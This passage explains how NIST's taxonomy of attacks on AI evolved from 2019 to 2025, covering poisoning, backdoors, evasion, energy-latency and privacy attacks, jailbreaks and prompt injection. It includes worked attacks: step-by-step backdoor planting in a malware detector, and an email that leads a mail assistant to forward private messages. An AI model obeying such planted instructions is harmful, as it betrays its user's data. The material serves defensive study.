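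The last objection is that NIST was contradicting its own cybersecurity vocabulary. SEI asked for an explicit mapping between the two and listed terms that clashed, including these:

| Term | Tabassi and colleagues | Definition recommended by SEI |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Someone who carries out or intends harmful activities | Someone who is not authorised to access or change information, or who works to defeat its protections |
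| Integrity | Violated when the attacker induces a chosen output or behaviour | Guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction |
| Availability | Violated when users lose normal functions, such as accuracy, quality or access | Timely and reliable access to information and use of it |

These differences matter in practice. A defender can check whether someone has authorisation, but can only guess at their intentions. A misleading sticker on a road sign can cause a car to make an error without altering any stored information, so a security officer who uses the right-hand column might not recognise that error as a failure of integrity. "Poisoning" also already had a meaning in network security, where it can refer to planting false entries in the records that computers use to find websites.

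Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) described the wider gap between the two communities later that year, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They imagined assigning machine learning flaws identifiers from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the list most security teams use to track software flaws. When US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in a national database that NIST operates, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier.

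The CVE system could handle programming mistakes in TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, but it had no established place for weaknesses in learning algorithms themselves, although researchers knew them well. Security teams had probably last dealt with a flaw in an algorithm in 2008, when practical attacks appeared on MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints of data. So even if researchers and security teams agreed on what "evasion" meant, they had no procedure for reporting it.

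### The replacement of March 2023

NIST never finished the 2019 draft. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which had released the draft, was still reviewing comments in December 2020. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST, neither of whom had been an author of the 2019 draft, wrote its replacement. They thank SEI, Google, MIT, Georgia Tech, several US security agencies and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for comments on "the draft version of this paper", but do not describe what each organization proposed.

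Oprea and Vassilev based their taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They did not aim to cover everything, since a search of one preprint server for papers from 2021 and 2022 alone returned more than 5,000 results. They classify attacks along four dimensions:

1. the learning method and the stage at which the attack takes place;
2. the attacker's goals and objectives;
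3. the attacker's capabilities;
4. the attacker's knowledge.

The main types of attack are evasion, poisoning (of data or models) and privacy attacks (on data or models). Defences and consequences no longer have their own branches, and defences appear with the attacks they counter. The taxonomy's diagram groups attacks by the attacker's objective: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. NIST thus returned to the approach Tabassi and colleagues had criticised, which treats the harm as part of the attacker's intent.

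The diagram connects each attack with the capabilities it requires, which the Berkeley axes could not show. For example, a backdoor attack through data requires control over both the training data and the inputs to the deployed model. One of the six "capabilities", the label limit, is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

The new glossary has no entry for the old terms "causative" and "exploratory", and the reference list contains no paper with Barreno as first author. Oprea and Vassilev instead cite the schemes of Biggio and Roli and of Suciu and colleagues. Readers who want to trace "poisoning" back to "causative" in NIST's own words therefore need the withdrawn draft.

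Oprea and Vassilev also misplace some early work. They cite Kearns and Li as an early example of evasion, although that theorem is about an attacker who corrupts training data. They describe the attacks on SpamBayes as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data, but one of them, the dictionary attack, needed no knowledge of the victim's mail.

### Which objections did NIST meet?

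SEI's objection about classification had the clearest effect, although the new definitions are not all broader:

| Term | Tabassi and colleagues, 2019 | Oprea and Vassilev, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble learning | A classification method that uses several classifiers | An approach that combines the predictions of several models |
| Poisoning | Adding adversarial examples to training data to increase misclassification; alternatively, tampering with the algorithm | Any adversarial attack at training time |
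| Adversarial example | An input with a small "worst-case" change that makes a model give an incorrect answer | A modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify |

The new definition of poisoning covers models that predict numbers and models that cluster data, and Oprea and Vassilev cite attacks on both. They also removed "worst-case", a term SEI had questioned, from the definition of an adversarial example. But they replaced "incorrect answer" with misclassification, which narrows the definition in the respect SEI cared about most. The new wording does not cover one of their own examples, a recording altered so that speech-recognition software transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose.

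In response to the objection about deployed systems, NIST clarified the taxonomy's scope more than it widened it. Oprea and Vassilev include attacks through a model's public interface but exclude attacks on the platform that runs the model. In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues assign platform attacks to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies".

The boundary is not strict. Oprea and Vassilev's list of methods for extracting a model includes measuring a computer's electromagnetic emissions and disturbing its memory chips, neither of which uses the public interface. They also added attackers who change the source code or supply a tampered model. But they still have no class for corrupting benchmark data, since their "testing data control" refers to altering the inputs to a deployed model.

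NIST did not adopt the idea of a security policy. The term is missing from the 2023 glossary, and NIST classes an attack that changes the model's prediction as an integrity attack, so the specially designed hat would still count as one in the shop. Oprea and Vassilev do recognise that context matters when they call the level of risk an organisation should accept "highly contextual" and decline to recommend one.

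They also did not provide the mapping of terms that SEI had requested. SEI had asked NIST to add "adversary goals and objectives", meaning motives such as making money or gaining a business advantage. The 2023 draft has a dimension called "attacker goals and objectives", but it covers violations of availability, integrity and privacy, so a thief and a spy who steal the same model would be classified as having the same goal.

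The 2019 draft treated privacy as a kind of confidentiality, a view SEI had doubted. Oprea and Vassilev reversed this. They named confidentiality as one of the three main security violations, but they called their own category "privacy compromise" and included in it the theft of a company's model, which is a trade secret. They also defined availability attacks as those that degrade a model's overall performance, which was further from SEI's preferred definition than the 2019 wording. NIST (2025) moved closer to SEI's definition by referring to other users' timely and reliable access.

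### Language models before they had their own taxonomy

In March 2023, NIST still used a single taxonomy for all models. Oprea and Vassilev describe large language models as one kind of generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and produces similar examples. The poisoning category needed little adaptation to cover language models. Researchers had already planted backdoors in translation and question-answering models, and Oprea and Vassilev discuss these alongside backdoors in image classifiers.

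Privacy attacks were also easy to extend, because they do not depend on errors. Nicholas Carlini and others had inserted made-up text, known as canaries, into a language model's training data and extracted it from the trained model. Later work found the same risk in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and showed that larger models tend to memorise more. Oprea and Vassilev warn that language models' training data inevitably include some addresses and phone numbers, and that a model is more likely to leak information that appears often in them.

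Prompt injection appears only in the closing discussion and glossary of the 2023 report. Oprea and Vassilev define it as giving a generative system malicious instructions that make it write about a topic its designers prohibited. NIST now calls this a jailbreak when the instructions come from the user. The 2023 definition does not mention instructions that a third party hides in a document.

Three of the four dimensions could describe such an attack. It takes place after deployment, and the attacker only needs to send queries and doesn't need to know the model's internals. The attacker's goal is harder to classify. The chatbot remains available to others, it need not reveal any secrets, and there is no correct label for its output. Oprea and Vassilev acknowledge that a manipulated chatbot could give people harmful advice, and that such harms go "beyond the traditional harms considered by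 AML" (adversarial machine learning).

Oprea and Vassilev accepted comments on the draft until 30 September 2023, a longer comment period than in 2019, when it lasted less than seven weeks. They specifically asked about the latest attacks and about new terms that needed standardising. For the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues added the type of system, predictive or generative, as a fifth dimension and gave each type its own taxonomy.

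## How does the 2025 NIST report classify attacks on predictive AI?

In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether the system is predictive or generative, whether the attack takes place in training or after deployment, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, they use a diagram like the one in the 2023 draft, with a circle for each goal and lines from each class of attack to the capabilities it needs. They don't classify attacks by type of data, so altered photographs and altered emails can belong to the same class.

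In 2025 NIST also added an index that gives each class an identifier, so that readers can look up an attack and the defences against it. All the identifiers begin with "NISTAML". Evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022, or .022 for short.

The scheme leaves out attacks on the platform that runs a model. It also leaves out design flaws that make a model inaccurate when nobody is attacking it, because the research literature on adversarial machine learning does not cover them. In SEI's people-counter example, a hat designed to fool the model is in scope, but an ordinary winter hat that hides its wearer is not.

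### The three goals

An availability breakdown (.01) disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's services. An integrity violation (.02) makes the system perform poorly on its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise (.03) leaks restricted or proprietary information, such as details of the training data or the model's parameters and architecture.

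These definitions place some attacks under a different goal than earlier ones did. Suppose a company corrupts a filter's training data so that it blocks a competitor's bid and nothing else. Barreno and colleagues treated this as an availability attack because the filter blocks a legitimate message. Under the 2025 definitions, it fits more naturally as an integrity violation, since the filter gives the verdict the attacker wanted and still works for everyone else. Poisoning that makes a filter misclassify most messages is an availability attack, even if the filter answers every query on time. Vassilev and colleagues reason that such damage effectively prevents people from using the model.

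Vassilev and colleagues chose "privacy" over "confidentiality" to follow the usage of researchers in this field. The report uses "data confidentiality" more narrowly. Cryptographic methods can keep training data secret while a model learns from them, but an attacker may still be able to extract information about the data from the trained model's outputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adopts NIST's taxonomy but lists its three violations as integrity, availability and confidentiality.

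### The six capabilities

| Capability | What it means | Classes that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can add or change some training examples | Data poisoning (.013), targeted poisoning (.024), all data-based backdoors |
| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters | Model poisoning (.011, .026) |
| Testing data control | The attacker can change inputs to the deployed model | Evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023) |
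| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021) |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the learning algorithm's code, such as its random number generator | Some backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| Query access | The attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidence scores | Black-box evasion (.025), energy-latency attacks (.014), privacy attacks (.031 to .034) |

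The report separately classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, as white-box, gray-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and say that their main use is to test a system and its defences against the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defences are in place.

### A clean-label backdoor from start to finish

A malware detector labels programs as malicious or harmless, so it is a predictive system. Its owner trains it on files from a public sharing platform, where anyone can submit a program but antivirus software decides the label. An attacker can plant a backdoor in it as follows:

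1. The attacker chooses a trigger, which might be an unusual combination of values in parts of a file that do not affect what the program does.
2. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs and submits them. This requires training data control.
3. Antivirus software labels the programs as harmless, which they are. The attacker works under the label limit.
4. The owner trains the detector, which learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless program.
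5. After deployment, the attacker adds the trigger to malware, which requires testing data control. The detector accepts it.

In a hypothetical example, the detector uses naive Bayes and has trained on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious programs. The trigger occurs in two programs of each kind, so its presence doesn't affect the classification. If the attacker submits 100 harmless programs containing the trigger for training, it then occurs in 102 of 10,100 harmless programs, making it about 50 times more common among them than among malicious ones. For a file that would otherwise have 20 to 1 odds of being malware, adding the trigger changes the detector's estimate to about 2.5 to 1 odds of being harmless.

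The attacker wants a particular wrong prediction and leaves the detector working for other users, so the report classifies the goal as an integrity violation and gives the attack the identifier .021. Giorgio Severi and others demonstrated these attacks on detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. They chose small triggers using explainability techniques, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. Some methods of cleaning training data that had worked on image classifiers failed against these attacks.

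Changing one detail of the case changes its identifier. If the attacker could also label the submitted files, the attack would be ordinary backdoor poisoning (.023). If the attacker planted the trigger by altering the detector's parameters, it would be model poisoning (.026). If the owner had obtained the altered detector from a supplier, the attack could also count as supply-chain model poisoning (.051).

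### Other attacks on training

Data poisoning (.013) lowers the quality of the whole model. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with wrong labels, but these may need to make up a large share of the training set. More efficient versions calculate which examples will do the most damage. For linear regression, which predicts a number, researchers have chosen examples that maximise the model's average squared error. Vassilev and colleagues also place the attacks on SpamBayes in this class. They date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, although Stern and colleagues had poisoned a spam filter in 2004.

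In clean-label poisoning (.012), the attacker changes the training examples but leaves their labels correct. One published method trains a generative model to add noise to training pictures so that a classifier trained on them performs badly on ordinary pictures.

Targeted poisoning (.024) changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs. Ali Shafahi and others did this with a technique called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the network represents it internally in almost the same way as the fish. Someone labels the picture "dog", and a classifier that trains on it is likely to give the fish the same label. Later researchers poisoned subpopulations, meaning all the inputs that share certain features. This affects more than a few chosen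 inputs but less than the entire model.

The trigger in a backdoor poisoning attack (.023) can be a physical object. Emily Wenger and others poisoned face-recognition systems using triggers such as sunglasses and earrings.

Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a server that combines them. If ten participants each send one number and the server takes the average, nine honest updates of 1 and a malicious update of −9 average zero, and the model learns nothing. Servers can limit or discard extreme updates, but determined attackers can design updates that get past these checks. The report classifies attacks that lower the shared model's overall accuracy as .011, and attacks that plant a backdoor or change a few predictions as .026. Lowering overall accuracy usually requires control of a large percentage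 of the participants. Most backdoors planted through federated learning fade if the attacker's participants stop contributing regularly.

Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) covers malicious code in models or components that come from a supplier. The Dropout Attack manipulates dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. An attacker who controls the selection can make the finished model less accurate on chosen classes without changing the training data or labels.

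### Evasion with and without the model's parameters

Evasion (.022) covers changes to the input of a deployed model. Kevin Eykholt and others designed black and white stickers to go on a road sign, and these made a classifier misread the sign under varying physical conditions. Attackers usually need the model's parameters to calculate such changes directly.

In black-box evasion (.025), the attacker has only query access. If the model returns a confidence score *s*, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one part of the input at a time:

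$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{s(x+he_i)-s(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here *h* is a small step and *e<sub>i</sub>* indicates that only the *i*-th number in the input changes. The estimate takes two queries for each number. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a full estimate would take 301,056 queries, which an operator might well notice. Much of the research has therefore tried to reduce the number of queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already has the desired label and move it step by step towards the original, staying on the side of the model's decision boundary where the model still returns that label.

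Transfer from a substitute model may take no queries to the real model at all.

### Energy-latency attacks

Barreno and colleagues found no published examples of exploratory availability attacks on the learning components of systems. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) later presented some in *Sponge Examples*. In their slides, they ask "What about availability?" after pointing to large taxonomies of attacks on confidentiality and integrity.

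A sponge example is an input that makes a model use as much energy or time as possible. One version exploits chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues explain in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) that an average of 44% of the operations in the neural networks of one early study involved a zero and contributed nothing to the result. Without necessarily changing the prediction, the attacker alters the input so that more of the network's units produce nonzero values, which leaves the chip fewer operations to skip.

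According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), *Sponge Examples* reported that energy use and delay rose roughly 30-fold for language models whose parameters the attacker knew. In a black-box test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Other attacks exploit steps that take longer when a model finds more in its input. Object detectors propose many overlapping boxes, then compare them to remove duplicates. Gu and colleagues describe the Groundswell attack, which raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. If the software compared every pair, comparisons would rise from 5,050 to about 180 million. Total processing time rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. This exceeded the 30 milliseconds that Groundswell's designers allowed for a self-driving car, but the attack was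 conspicuous because the detector kept only 18% of its original detections. A less conspicuous version kept 64% and took 24 milliseconds, within the limit.

The stronger version harms both availability and integrity, although Vassilev and colleagues draw these goals as separate circles. The weaker version makes each picture take longer to process, but the car still meets its deadline. Gu and colleagues argue that whether a slower model counts as an availability failure depends on the surrounding system, such as how much spare time it has and how it handles late results.

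Vassilev and colleagues write that energy-latency attacks "require only black-box access to the model", and their diagram connects these attacks (.014) to query access alone. This fits the translation service but is too narrow for the whole class. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) finds that effective attacks require a detailed understanding of how the system produces its predictions. Gu and colleagues summarise an independent test of four attacks on object detectors, in which the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the model, so an attacker would have to know the exact target.

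An attacker can also cause the same slowdown in training. Cinà and colleagues consider a company that pays someone else to train a model. The dishonest trainer replaces the normal objective with

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}(x,y,w)-\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x,w)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss over the data *D*, where *w* stands for the model's parameters. The second sum, over a small subset *P*, measures how many of the network's units are active, and λ sets how heavily the trainer weights wasting energy. The trained model passes the company's accuracy test but uses more energy on every input, so the attacker does not have to send it anything after deployment.

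The measure *E* has to count active units rather than add up their magnitudes, because a chip can skip an operation only when a value is zero. Values of 10 and 0 have a larger combined magnitude than values of 1 and 1, but they let the chip skip an operation. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation to the number of nonzero values. They found that the size of *P* made little difference to the attack.

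NIST's glossary defines an energy-latency attack by its effects on computation and hardware and does not mention access, so sponge poisoning fits that category (.014). It also fits model poisoning against availability (.011) if it is classified by how the attacker gains access. Gu and colleagues also describe attackers who flip individual bits in a model's memory. In one case, 31 flips made an object detector about 20 times slower. Their survey avoids this overlap by recording separately which step of the computation uses more time or energy and how the attacker reaches it.

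### Privacy attacks

The four privacy classes differ in what the attacker learns.

Reconstruction (.032) recovers individual data from aggregate information. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten employees, $50,000, and the average for the nine who are not managers, $48,000. The ten salaries total $500,000 and the nine total $432,000, so the manager earns $68,000. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how an attacker could use many such statistics to recover individual records, even when the statistics contain errors. Researchers have since reconstructed training examples from the parameters of some neural networks.

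Samuel Yeom and others based a membership inference attack (.033) on the fact that training minimises a model's loss on the training examples. If the average training loss is 0.2 and the model's loss on someone's medical record is 0.05, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set. This attack needs far less computing than one that trains thousands of shadow models. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two are about equally precise at low false-positive rates.

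Property inference (.034) reveals a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients who have a certain disease. Giuseppe Ateniese and others introduced it using attacks with full access to the model. Harsh Chaudhari and others later showed that an attacker can infer the share more effectively by first poisoning the training data. Huang and colleagues had allowed for such causative privacy attacks in 2011, but NIST's diagram connects privacy only to query access.

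Model extraction (.031) is usually harder than extracting a logistic regression model. Matthew Jagielski and others showed that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model that always gives the same answers can take an impractical amount of computation. Attackers therefore usually settle for a model that performs about as well.

Separate classes are useful here because the defences differ. Differential privacy limits reconstruction and membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data. Several studies also found that it did not stop property inference.

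The strength of its protection also depends on the parameter ε. The US Census Bureau used a value of 19.61 for its 2020 release. Under the formula, that value would allow one person's record to make a result about 330 million times as likely. The real risk may be far lower, since such calculations assume the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by mounting privacy attacks on the model.

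### From the eight classes of 2010 to the classes of 2025

NIST has not published a translation from the Berkeley taxonomy. Comparing the definitions gives the following:

| Class in 2010 | Example | Closest class in 2025 | Goal in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted, integrity | Train a filter to accept one particular spam | Targeted poisoning (.024) or clean-label poisoning (.012) | Integrity |
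| Causative, indiscriminate, integrity | Train a filter to accept many kinds of spam | Backdoor poisoning (.023, .021) if the spams share a trigger; data poisoning (.013) if the filter becomes worse in general | Integrity or availability |
| Causative, targeted, availability | Train a filter to block a competitor's bid | Targeted poisoning (.024) | Integrity |
| Causative, indiscriminate, availability | Train a filter to block most legitimate mail | Data poisoning (.013) or clean-label poisoning (.012) | Availability |
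| Exploratory, targeted, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Evasion (.022, .025) | Integrity |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate, integrity | Disguise any spam that will get through | Evasion (.022, .025) | Integrity |
| Exploratory, targeted, availability | Drain the battery of one device | Energy-latency attack (.014) | Availability |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate, availability | Slow down a mail service for everyone | Energy-latency attack (.014) | Availability |

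Energy-latency attacks fill the two rows for which Barreno and colleagues had only ordinary denial-of-service attacks, but they do not cause the false positives that the group usually associated with availability. If an attacker sends inputs that make a deployed model reject something harmless, the NIST report would classify this as an evasion attack, which violates integrity rather than availability.

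The four privacy classes and direct tampering with a finished model have no counterpart in the table.

Vassilev and colleagues keep the old specificity axis only for poisoning, where they distinguish damage to the whole model from damage to a few inputs or to inputs with a trigger. They do not divide evasion this way, so a change calculated for one photograph has the same identifier as a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the photographs an attacker adds it to. They also use "targeted" in both its senses, for chosen inputs in poisoning and for a chosen wrong label in evasion.

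### Overlapping classes and identifiers

The identifiers often fail Howard and Longstaff's tests of separate classes and consistent results.

Clean-label poisoning has the same identifier, .012, under both availability and integrity, so readers cannot tell the attacker's goal from the number alone. The number also falls within the range used for availability attacks, .011 to .014. Model poisoning also serves both goals, but it has a separate identifier for each and a third for supply chains. There may be a practical reason for the difference, but Vassilev and colleagues do not give one.

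"Clean-label" (.012) describes a limit on the attacker, while "targeted" (.024) describes the result, so one attack can be both. Feature collision meets both definitions, as does StingRay, the attack by Suciu and colleagues in which other people correctly label the attacker's apps. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which Vassilev and colleagues discuss under .013, also fits the definition of clean-label poisoning, because the attack messages really were spam.

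The report gives black-box evasion its own identifier because of what the attacker knows and can query, although knowledge is meant to be a separate dimension, and it gives black-box poisoning no such identifier. The report also defines attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a training record works out a sensitive detail in the rest, but does not list it in the index.

The index lists "Supply chain" (.05) alongside the three attacker goals, although it is a route of attack. The diagram has no fourth circle for it, because a company that installs a tampered model may lose accuracy, let malware through or leak data, depending on what the attacker wanted. The separate heading helps people who check suppliers find these attacks, whatever their purpose.

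The report also seems to put one of its examples under the wrong goal. Some industrial plants use attack detectors that retrain on data from the plant's sensors. An attacker can imitate the signals of faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe this under availability poisoning, but causing missed attacks fits both their definition of an integrity violation and the 2010 definition.

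These overlaps matter little to a reader using the index to find defences, since an attack with two identifiers leads to two relevant passages. They matter more to anyone who counts incidents or compares tests by identifier. Records kept for those purposes would need to state the attacker's goal and capabilities alongside the identifier. They should also state which version of the index was used, because since June 2025 NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page that lists the predictive classes.

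## Where did NIST place jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse?

In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues classify a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the system's primary user attacks it through their own input. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Both are techniques, while misuse is one of four attacker goals. Misuse replaced abuse, the fourth goal in the January 2024 edition, and this change moved several attacks from one class to another.

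### What changed between the two editions

| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Availability, integrity, privacy, abuse | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse enablement |
| Capabilities | Training data control, query access, resource control, source code control | Training data control, query access, resource control, model control |
| Main attack classes | Supply-chain attacks, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection | Supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks, indirect prompt injection |
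| Goals that the text gives for indirect prompt injection | All four | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| Predictive attacks named as also applying to generative AI | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model extraction, evasion | Data poisoning, model poisoning, model extraction |
| Terms dropped or added in 2025 | Dropped: abuse violation, deserialization vulnerability | Added: misuse enablement, direct prompting attack, fine-tuning circumvention |

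Much of the older scheme carried over. Attackers can still poison training data or models, and their knowledge still ranges from white-box to black-box. The three older goals also changed little. For example, an integrity violation is now defined by output that suits the attacker, rather than by predictions.

Attackers have resource control if they can change documents or web pages that the model will read at run time. This capability has no close equivalent in the predictive taxonomy. Someone who evades a spam filter writes the whole message that the filter classifies, whereas an attacker with resource control contributes one part of an input that otherwise comes from other people.

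Prompt extraction is a new kind of privacy compromise that targets the system prompt. A developer places these instructions before the user's text, for example to make the model act as a concise financial assistant, and companies may regard them as trade secrets. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues reported that a small set of fixed queries could extract more than 60% of prompts "across all model and dataset pairs", but in 2025 they changed "all" to "certain".

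In fine-tuning circumvention, an attacker with model control trains the model further until it stops refusing requests, so no special prompt is needed. The attacker can fine-tune downloaded parameters or use a fine-tuning service offered by the developer. The attack resembles the causative attacks of the Berkeley taxonomy because it influences learning, but the attacker is usually the person who will use the resulting model.

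The 2025 edition no longer covers deserialization, a flaw in some file formats that lets a downloaded model run hidden code when software opens it. That flaw doesn't depend on how models learn from data, so leaving it out fits the limits Vassilev and colleagues set for the field. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation from the same spring, still included it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

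A large language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose an application joins a system prompt *s*, a user's request *u* and a retrieved document *d*. The probability of a reply *y* is then

$$P(y\mid s,u,d)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid s\circ u\circ d\circ y_{<t})$$

where ∘ means joining texts end to end, and *y<sub><t</sub>* is the part of the reply already written. Each new token depends on the whole sequence. The developer intends *s* as instructions and *d* as material to read, but both reach the model as the same kind of input. If *d* contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it.

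Developers can put tags around untrusted text, tell the model to ignore instructions inside the tags, or train it to give some parts of the input priority over others. Vassilev and colleagues list these defences but report that none offers full protection. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev considered attacks on AI in general more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

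Both editions compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for database commands. A carelessly written website might insert the text from its search box directly into a command. If a visitor types part of a command there, the database carries it out. In both cases, an attacker sends instructions through a channel meant for data.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objected in December 2025 to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models do not enforce any real separation between instructions and data, according to the summary of the NCSC's argument in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. Computer Weekly's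 *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported that the agency feared people who equate the two attacks put their systems at risk, and that it thought prompt injection might be much worse.

The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable". It advises designers to assume an attacker could directly access any tool the model can use, and to limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. Vassilev and colleagues had already advised designers to assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. The two therefore disagree mostly about the comparison with SQL injection, which describes the flaw accurately enough but may suggest that a reliable fix exists.

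The definition of prompt injection also changed. The 2024 glossary has one entry for "prompt injection", about getting a chatbot to allow unauthorised actions, and another for "prompt injections", about making it write on a prohibited topic. The 2025 glossary has a single entry, which defines the attack as exploiting the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. If someone downloads a model, gives it no system prompt and persuades it to answer a request it was trained to refuse, that is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, because there is no trusted prompt to exploit. The broader term "direct prompting attack" covers it.

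The 2025 edition is inconsistent about jailbreaks, however. Its glossary limits them to direct prompting attacks, but the text also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect prompt injection.

### One email, several goals

Consider an assistant that can read and send its user's mail. An attack that Vassilev and colleagues mention could go as follows:

1. The attacker writes an email with instructions to forward certain private messages to an outside address. The instructions may be in text that the recipient cannot see.
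2. The attacker sends the email to the user. This gives the attacker resource control, because the inbox is a resource that the assistant reads.
3. The user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
4. The software adds the email to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the user's request.
5. The model generates a command to forward the messages, and the mail program carries it out.

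In the 2025 scheme, this is a deployment-stage attack on a generative system. The attacker needs resource control but very little knowledge of the model, and does not need to query it. The goal is a privacy compromise, and the specific class is "compromising connected resources" (.039).

If the attacker changes only what the instructions ask for, the goal changes too:

| The email contains instructions to | Goal in 2024 | Goal in 2025 |
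|---|---|---|
| Forward private mail | Privacy | Privacy |
| Carry out a long task before answering | Availability | Availability |
| Give a false summary of other messages | Integrity and abuse | Integrity |
| Recommend a fraudulent website | Abuse | Integrity |
| Send similar emails to all the user's contacts | Abuse | Integrity |

Indirect prompt injection appears under several goals because the term describes how the attacker's text reaches the model, not what the attacker wants the model to do. The same is true of poisoning, but an attacker who poisons a spam filter can only change whether it delivers or blocks a message. An attacker who injects prompts into a mail assistant has many more options, because the assistant can do nearly anything its user can do with a mailbox.

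Goals can also overlap within a single attack. When the assistant forwards private mail, it also commits an integrity violation as the 2025 edition defines it, because it fails in its intended task and produces output that suits the attacker. Nearly every successful indirect injection meets that definition. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge one such "blend of integrity and privacy attacks" but give no rule for choosing between the labels. Anyone recording attacks would do best to note both labels, or to reserve "integrity" for cases where the altered output is itself the harm.

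The evidence behind these divisions is narrow. For most of the examples in both editions, Vassilev and colleagues cite a single study, in which Kai Greshake and others demonstrated attacks on services such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. The study shows that one technique can serve many purposes, but not which of them real attackers pursue.

### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

In January 2024, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that an abuse violation occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples included promoting hate speech, inciting violence and creating malicious code. Taken literally, the definition also covers an email that makes an assistant forward private mail, and many other attacks that belong under the other three attacker goals.

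The rest of the 2024 edition uses "abuse" for two different situations. In direct prompt injection, a user gets past safeguards to obtain propaganda, malware or phishing messages. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider uses someone else's chatbot for fraud, malware distribution or manipulation. Researchers had, for instance, made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize. The glossary does not define abuse.

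When NIST announced the report on 4 January 2024, it defined abuse attacks more narrowly, as inserting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. This definition leaves out the jailbreaks that the report called abuse. It also describes false information, whereas an indirect prompt injection typically contains instructions.

The table applies both 2024 definitions, and the one that replaced them in 2025, to some hypothetical cases:

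| Case | Abuse in the 2024 report? | Abuse in the 2024 announcement? | Misuse enablement in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get a phishing email | Yes | No, because nobody altered a source | Yes |
| An outsider plants false claims on a web page, and a search chatbot repeats them | Yes | Yes | No, this is an integrity violation |
| A user gets a phishing email from a model without safeguards | Probably | No | No, because there is no restriction to get round |
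| A user makes an airline's chatbot discuss football, which its owner has tried to block | Unclear | No | Yes, although it harms nobody |

Other accounts of the 2024 report defined abuse in several ways. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Identifies Main Types of Adversarial Machine Learning Threats* repeated the announcement's definition. SC Media described abuse as the use of AI tools as weapons, for example to write malware. Robust Intelligence, which employed two of the report's authors, described it as using a model's capabilities to create harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks. Vassilev's March 2024 slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, defined abuse much as the report did but gave examples only under indirect prompt injection.

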